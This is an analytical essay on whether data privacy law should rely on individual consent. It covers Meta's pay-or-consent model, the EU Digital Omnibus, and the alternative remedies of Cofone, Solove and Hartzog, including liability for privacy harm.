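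It has not done so. The court had said that a company could offer an equivalent service to people who refuse consent, if necessary for "an appropriate fee". In November 2023 Meta began asking European users either to accept personalised ads or to pay at least €9.99 a month. The EU's data protection authorities jointly said in April 2024 that large platforms offering only these two options will in most cases not obtain valid consent. That November Meta lowered the price and added a free version with less personalised ads. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for the original choice, under a separate law on large platforms. It announced in December that Meta would give users a new choice from January 2026.

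Users have gained the ability to refuse full personalisation without paying. But the court required much less than the conversation an anaesthetist has with a patient, and Meta responded to the consent rule by charging users who refused. The case therefore does not refute Guggenberger's claim that truly strict consent would stop the practice, but it suggests that courts and regulators will hesitate to require such strict consent when a service is popular and free.

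In *Europeans should be allowed to trade personal data*, Heidhues, Jacobson and colleagues (2026) regard rules that make data sharing nearly impossible as one of two unworkable extremes, the other being the unrestricted access platforms have today. They argue that sharing creates real value and that the problem is large platforms capturing almost all of it.

In his reply to commentators, Cofone accepts much of Guggenberger's argument. He quotes with approval the line that meaningful consent is incompatible with a business model of extracting data to manipulate behaviour. If both are right about this, they disagree mostly about method. Guggenberger shows that a consent rule can restrict data use indirectly, while Cofone would restrict it directly. An indirect limit saves lawmakers from deciding which uses are harmful, but it is crude, because it stops harmless uses that involve millions of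 people and allows harmful ones whenever a company can collect the signatures. Orlando (2025), in *Reflections upon 'The Privacy Fallacy' by Ignacio Cofone*, suggests a way to combine the two approaches within the GDPR. He argues that consent is invalid whenever another mandatory rule, such as a ban on distorting people's behaviour, prohibits the processing.

### An ideal decision-maker

In *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law*, Bougiakiotis (2026) argues that consent should be abolished because even an ideally informed and rational person would be deciding for others as well as for herself. He therefore rejects the assumption, shared by both sides so far, that consent would be worth having if people understood enough.

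Cofone's moral argument applies the harm principle, which holds that people's freedom to choose ends where they harm others. Data about one person reveal things about other people, so someone who shares her data imposes burdens on them without considering their interests. Her consent therefore cannot justify the sharing. His economic argument treats privacy as a public good, like clean air, which everyone benefits from but no individual has enough reason to protect.

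Suppose a company offers each of 100 similar people a €5 discount for sharing data. Each person's data make the company slightly better at charging everyone in the group more, which costs every member 10 cents. Sharing therefore leaves a person €4.90 better off than not sharing, whatever the others do. But if all 100 share, each gains €5 and loses €10, so everyone ends up €5 worse off even though nobody has made a mistake or misread a policy.

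The example depends on the data being harmful. If the data helped doctors treat a disease, each person might share too little, because most of the benefit would go to others. AEI makes this complaint about the GDPR, which it thinks gives individuals a veto that lets them damage a public good. Bougiakiotis and AEI both object to individuals deciding something that affects everyone, but Bougiakiotis wants less sharing and AEI wants more. Which of them is right depends on what a company does with the data, and people's consent does not determine that.

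Cofone's argument is stronger against treating consent as sufficient than against requiring it at all. A woman's agreement to a genetic study does not make the study fair to her brother, but it would still be wrong to take her DNA without asking. Other limits could protect her brother while she kept the right to refuse. Bougiakiotis would give people control through data rights, such as access and erasure, instead of consent. Cofone has also moved away from consent. In *Beyond Data Ownership* he wanted to combine consent requirements with a right to sue for privacy harm, but in the book he would "ideally" have data protection law abandon its consent provisions.

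### The Digital Omnibus

Industry groups also argue against relying on consent. CIPL (2024), a think tank that technology companies help to fund, describes GDPR-style consent as often insufficient, ineffective or impracticable, and recommends that lawmakers look to contractual necessity and legitimate interest instead. The company itself is the first to judge whether these grounds apply.

The European Commission took a step in this direction on 19 November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. Websites would no longer need consent to use cookies for certain low-risk purposes, and they would have to follow a choice that users had made once in their browser. The Commission claimed that half of private websites and 80 percent of public ones could then do without consent banners. Bruegel welcomed parts of the proposal but warned that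 companies might read the exceptions too broadly.

The member states changed the package considerably in their October 2026 position:

| | Commission's proposal | Member states' position |
|---|---|---|
| Choice made once in the browser | Websites must obey it, except media services | Dropped |
| After a user refuses cookies | No new request for six months | No new request for four months |
| Cookies that need no consent | A list of low-risk purposes | Six purposes, including a site's own anonymous visitor counts |
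| Developing and running AI | Legitimate interest | Legitimate interest |
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged, with new rules for pseudonymised data |

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the browser setting was the one part civil society groups had welcomed, and that Germany and France opposed it because they feared for European businesses. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) attributes its removal to intensive lobbying. A CERRE study, supported by Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, found no evidence that people would make better-informed choices through browser signals than through clicks, and feared that the signals would lead to more paywalls. The first point is fair, since a single setting can't reflect what each website does. But it would at least have avoided the dark patterns on each website, and the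 member states put nothing comparable in its place.

The privacy group noyb is the harshest critic of the agreed text on AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the text a "digital expropriation" and claims that AI companies' interests would automatically override people's rights. That claim seems overstated. KIberblick points out that a company relying on legitimate interest must still weigh its interests against those of the people affected, and that sensitive data, such as health records, could remain in training data only if they were included incidentally. A developer that found such data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs.

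But noyb has a good point about the other safeguards. The member states' text refers to people's right to object and companies' duty to organise their compliance, but the GDPR already contains both. The Omnibus would confirm that developers do not need consent, but would add little protection in its place. As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is law.

Cofone rejects consent because he wants firmer limits on what companies do. Under the Omnibus, people would instead depend largely on the right to object, which has the same weakness as consent because it relies on them to protect themselves. Someone who has never used a chatbot would have to find out that a developer holds her old forum posts, then object before it trains a model on them, because removing them from a trained model is much harder than deleting a record.

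## What Cofone, Solove and Hartzog would put in consent's place

Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, agree with Cofone that the law should stop relying on people to protect themselves. All three think people can't judge what companies will do with their data, that nobody could keep up with the requests for consent, and that one person's choice affects others. As a remedy, Solove would keep consent but let it authorise much less, Hartzog would make companies loyal to the people who trust them, and Cofone would make companies pay for the harm they cause.

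### Solove's weak licence

In 2013 Solove argued that privacy self-management fails because people are bad at weighing privacy risks, and because even someone good at it would face far too many companies. He did not conclude that the law should drop consent, since a government that decided for everyone would take away people's freedom to choose. He called this conflict the "consent dilemma".

Solove proposes a way to address the problems with privacy consent in *Murky Consent* (2024). He borrows the philosopher Heidi Hurd's idea that consent is "moral magic", which can turn a trespass into a dinner party. He thinks most privacy consent is a fiction and has no such power. Real consent would have to be informed and free of coercion and undue manipulation, and people would have to be able to weigh the benefits and drawbacks. But they never see a company's contracts with the firms that receive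 their data, and if the company published them all, there would be too much to read.

Solove also thinks stricter consent requirements can make things worse. He argues that a company relying on notice-and-choice has some reason to be careful, because nobody believes that a person who fails to opt out has agreed to anything. Someone who clicks "accept" to get rid of a banner gives the company a record of express consent, which may embolden it. The argument is clever, but he offers little evidence for it, and the American data trade grew under notice-and-choice without becoming noticeably cautious.

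He still would not abolish consent. Some people gladly trade their data for discounts, and others want an app to track them. People make most decisions with poor information, so if the law overrode every flawed choice, officials would have to rule on nearly every use of data. In a footnote he concedes that such a system might be no more controlling than the present one, in which people have little real choice.

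Solove would instead treat a click as "murky consent", a weak licence that people can revoke and regulators can declare invalid. A company relying on it would have four duties:

- **Obtaining consent appropriately.** The riskier the use, the more demanding the request must be. Notice-and-choice may be enough for low risks, while high risks call for warnings and steps that slow people down. Trickery is never allowed.
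- **Respecting reasonable expectations.** A company could not start training AI on its customers' data just by adding a line to its privacy notice.
- **Loyalty.** The company must put people's interests before its own, so most clauses that waive the right to sue would be invalid.
- **Avoiding unreasonable risk**, either to the person or to society. Shoppers may buy unhealthy food, but the law does not let them agree to buy tainted food.

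These standards are deliberately vague. Solove wants companies to feel that they are "walking a minefield" when they use personal data, so that they take care. That might work on a large company with good lawyers and a reputation to lose, but a small data broker may assume that nobody will ever check, which is why Solove insists on rigorous enforcement.

He also seems to want two incompatible things. He says murky consent should be invalid if "it is a bad deal for people", but he keeps consent partly so that people can make unwise choices, and he points out that reasonable people buy lottery tickets. If regulators struck down every bad deal, people would have little of that freedom left. Either way, the duties provide most of the protection, and consent mainly adds a right to refuse.

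### Hartzog on control and loyalty

Hartzog objects to making control the goal of privacy law, even when companies ask for consent politely. In an interview for Hendrix's *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI* (2024), he calls control overwhelming, illusory and myopic. It is overwhelming because people face the same choice thousands of times. It is illusory because the company picks the options, and users can't call Google and ask it to track them only when they are lost or going out for a pizza. It is myopic because individual choices can add up to a bad result for society. For example, each time people unlock a phone with their face, they get a little more used to having their face scanned.

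Hartzog's earlier paper with Neil Richards of Washington University, *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), distinguishes three defects in digital consent. Consent is unwitting when people do not understand what they are agreeing to, coerced when they would lose too much by refusing, and incapacitated when it comes from people, such as children, who cannot validly agree. Clearer notices would not help a child, or a jobseeker who has to accept an employer's terms.

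A cookie banner fails their conditions for valid consent because people see one on almost every website and have little reason to take it seriously. Sending off a DNA sample comes closer to meeting them because few people do it more than once, but most would struggle to picture the harm.

Richards and Hartzog would rely on trust instead. A company that invites people to trust it would owe them a duty of loyalty and could not use their data against their best interests. The law already imposes similar duties on trustees and lawyers, whose work is hard for the people they serve to check. In 2019 Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. A statute could specify which duty comes first, so this conflict seems fixable. It is harder to extend the duty to people who have no relationship with the company, such as the brother of a 23andMe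 customer.

Hartzog's other proposals fill part of this gap. He wants rules on design, because design makes some behaviour easier and some harder. He would also ban a few technologies outright, including facial recognition. These measures protect bystanders as well as customers. He leaves room for individual choice but wants people protected "no matter what they choose".

In *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy as Control*, Solove and Hartzog (2024) distrust control for a bleaker reason, because they think people will give it up. In one of Kafka's stories, a father tells his son to drown himself, and the son does. In another, a man waits outside a gate for years, until he dies, because a doorkeeper advised him not to go in. Even if companies stop using dark patterns, Solove and Hartzog expect people with opt-in rights to opt in, and people with property rights in their data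 to sell those rights for trinkets. They would replace the Individual Control Model with a Societal Structure Model, in which the law limits what organisations may do regardless of what individuals decide. They think AI makes the need for this change clearer, because AI systems assess each person using data about millions of others.

Kafka's fiction is not evidence of how people respond to cookie banners, and those who accept all cookies without being tricked may simply not mind. Cofone argues that people cannot calculate the risk, which is a kinder explanation than self-betrayal. The difference affects whether better information would help, but on either explanation more control would do little to protect people.

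### Cofone's liability for harm

Cofone would pay less attention to how companies collect data and more to what they do with it. In Frank Pasquale's summary of the proposal, in *Valuing Privacy Harms while Structuring Data Governance* (2024), the law would prohibit high-risk practices, hold companies to flexible standards, such as collecting no more data than a task needs, and let people sue for harm. Companies could not escape liability through their terms of service.

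In his May 2025 essay, Cofone compares this to driving. Drivers must keep to the speed limit and have working headlights, but a driver who obeys every traffic rule can still be liable for negligence if he hits someone. Lawmakers cannot foresee every dangerous manoeuvre, so courts judge some of them afterwards. Privacy law mostly lacks this later review, and a company that has completed the required paperwork usually avoids liability.

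On the Institute for Ethics in AI podcast, Cofone said a data protection statute could establish liability in a single sentence. A company that profits from using people's information against them, or from exposing them to known harms, would be liable for the harm they then face, whether or not it had broken a more specific rule.

Limiting the rule to "known" harms could let a company defend itself with Cofone's best argument against consent, which is that nobody can predict what companies will infer from data. The company might even avoid studying the risks so that it would not know about them. A statute could fix this by covering harms that the company should have known about, which is closer to how negligence works for drivers.

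Cofone also needs an account of harm, because companies constantly learn things about people, usually without harming them. He separates privacy loss, which happens whenever others come to know more about someone, from privacy harm, which is a loss that wrongs that person. He calls the wrong informational exploitation, which means profiting from people's information while disregarding the harm this does them. A contact-tracing app that gathered only what it needed to contain a pandemic would cause a loss of privacy but no privacy harm.

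Privacy harm is also separate from its consequences. In Cofone's example, a malicious colleague reveals a worker's invisible disability to a prejudiced employer, who fires the worker. Compensation for the dismissal would not make up for the exposure, which was a wrong in itself. The "privacy fallacy" in Cofone's book title is calling privacy valuable but compensating people only for tangible consequences, such as a lost job.

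He thinks liability would also be fairer to careful companies. A data protection officer and impact assessments cost about the same whether a company's practices are safe or dangerous, whereas damages fall mostly on companies with dangerous practices. This holds only if victims can trace the harm, and harm from a car crash is much easier to trace than harm from a leaked inference. Elettra Bietti, one of the book's commentators, worries about hiring software that slowly narrows a group's opportunities without rejecting any obviously qualified candidate. Cofone accepts that such cases need rules and audits in advance.

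Solove has since moved closer to this position. According to Schneier on Security's *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026), he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for liability for negligent or reckless design and for algorithms that cause harm, as well as fiduciary duties and strict limits on collection.

### One sale of location data

Suppose a woman installs an app that shows her partner where she is. She accepts terms that allow the company to share her location with "selected third parties". The company sells three months of her location history to a data broker, and a man who has been harassing her buys it and finds her home. Under notice-and-choice, the company has broken no promise, although the FTC could try to challenge the sale as unfair.

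Solove would say her consent did not cover the sale, because she expected her partner to see her location, not strangers. The company would therefore have been in the wrong before the man bought anything. Hartzog would call the sale disloyal. He might also require a design that deleted her past movements, because the app kept three months of them when her partner needed only her current position. Cofone would make the company pay because it profited from exposing her to a known danger, and he might support banning such sales altogether.

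The three remedies come apart when the facts change:

| Change to the case | Solove | Hartzog | Cofone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody misuses the data | The sale is still outside her consent | The sale is still disloyal | The company is liable if it exploited her, even without further damage |
| The data also reveal where her sister lives | The sister is protected mainly by the duty to avoid risks to society | Loyalty may not reach the sister, but design rules would | The sister could sue too |
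| The company explains the sale clearly and pays her €5 a month | Her consent may count if the risk is reasonable | It depends on whether the sale is against her interests | Her agreement does not settle whether the company exploited her |

Cofone's remedy works best for the sister. Unless the prospect of paying damages deters the company, it may come too late for the woman herself, because damages are paid after the man has found her home. She would also have to work out which of her apps sold the data. These problems are a good reason to combine liability with prohibitions, as Cofone does.

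### What counts as harm

The €5 sale is a difficult case for Cofone because the woman may really want it. Cofone compares privacy with product safety, where a buyer cannot accept the risk that her car engine will catch fire. Guggenberger replies that people express themselves by sharing intimate photographs or facts about their sexuality, whereas nobody wants to express her identity by losing an arm. He doubts that a court can tell whether such sharing is harmful without asking what the person wanted, which makes consent relevant again.

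Cofone answers that courts should use an objective standard, asking how a reasonable person would be affected without investigating each victim's preferences. This works for hacked passwords and for the sale to the harasser. It works less well for photographs, because a reasonable person's reaction depends on whether she chose to publish them. Even battery, to which Cofone compares data harms, usually depends on consent, since a surgeon who operates with permission does not commit battery.

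So Guggenberger is right that consent still matters under a liability regime. But this does little to weaken Cofone's argument, because he objects only to treating a click on a privacy policy as consent. A court can ask whether a woman agreed to the publication of a particular photograph without treating such a click as her answer.

Nikita Aggarwal (2024), in *Autonomy v. Autonomy in the Information Economy*, worries about the opposite mistake of calling too much harmful. She notes that 49 million Americans have credit files with missing or insufficient data, which makes it hard for them to borrow on good terms. Lenders who used more data and drew more inferences could offer some of them better loans, which would improve their access to housing and education. If the law treated every inference as a harm, its protections would keep these people from getting those loans.

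The distinction between loss and harm resolves this. The applicants lose privacy when a lender studies their rent payments, but the lender harms them only if it exploits them. Cofone says treating all data processing as harmful would be bad law. Aggarwal also wants regulators to concentrate on harmful uses, so the two largely agree.

But the distinction doesn't establish which uses are exploitative. For example, a lender that used to charge everyone with a thin credit file 20 percent interest might look at their rent payments and start charging 14 percent to the reliable payers and 26 percent to the others. The people paying 26 percent could say that the lender profits from using their information against them, which is almost exactly what Cofone's model sentence prohibits. The lender would say that it is pricing risk. Cofone objects to companies charging people more because the companies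 infer that those people badly need a product. This suggests he would treat risk pricing differently, but his sentence does not distinguish the two. In *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 2*, Cofone (2025) accepts Elana Zeide's point that courts would have to make choices about "highly contested values".

### What the harm is worth, and who decides

Pasquale supports Cofone's proposal but asks how courts would value the harm. He describes a mailing by the insurer Aetna whose clear envelope windows revealed that about 12,000 people had been taking HIV drugs. Aetna settled for $17 million, or about $1,400 per person. Most people were due at least $500, and those who had suffered more could claim up to $20,000. Pasquale imagines that one person in a thousand was disowned or fired as a result, at a cost of $1 million or more each. Those 12 or so people would have lost about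 $12 million or more in total, and the settlement would have paid them at most $240,000.

Cofone replies that courts already value harms like these. They could treat exploitation as an injury to dignity. The European Court of Human Rights awards damages for such injuries in about two-thirds of the cases where it finds a privacy violation, and the average award is €16,000. Courts could instead base damages on the emotional distress a reasonable person would suffer, an approach that has produced awards as high as $100,000 in some common law jurisdictions. Regulators could also impose fines, which do not have to match anyone's loss.

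This answers the claim that nobody can value an intangible harm, but it doesn't show how to value one that a company inflicts on millions of people at once. At €16,000 each, the nearly seven million customers in the 23andMe breach would be owed about €112 billion. No court would award that, and Illinois legislators have already limited damages when the potential total became enormous. Cofone would need smaller awards for mass cases or some way to distinguish people who were badly hurt from those who were barely affected, which is the problem Pasquale found in the Aetna settlement.

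Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, also wants more liability, but she objects that Cofone pays too little attention to who interprets and enforces the law. Cofone criticises the GDPR for relying on procedure and prefers the EU's AI Act, which bans certain practices. But the EU's Court of Justice has used the EU's charter of fundamental rights to interpret data protection law broadly, while the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue and leaves much of its detail to standard-setting bodies.

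In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches to a government list that included suspected terrorists. The US Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not sue in federal court because the agency had not sent their reports to anyone, so they had suffered no concrete harm. Even if Congress enacted Cofone's sentence word for word, many people whom a company had exploited without tangible damage might still be unable to sue in federal court.

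Cofone largely concedes the point. He quotes Kaminski with approval and admits that giving courts more power could have serious drawbacks in some countries. Her objection applies equally to Solove and Hartzog, since someone has to decide which risks are unreasonable and which uses are disloyal. When Hendrix asked who would decide, Hartzog pointed to values the law already protects, such as honesty and equality. But judges who share those values can still disagree about whether a company that sells location data has been honest enough.
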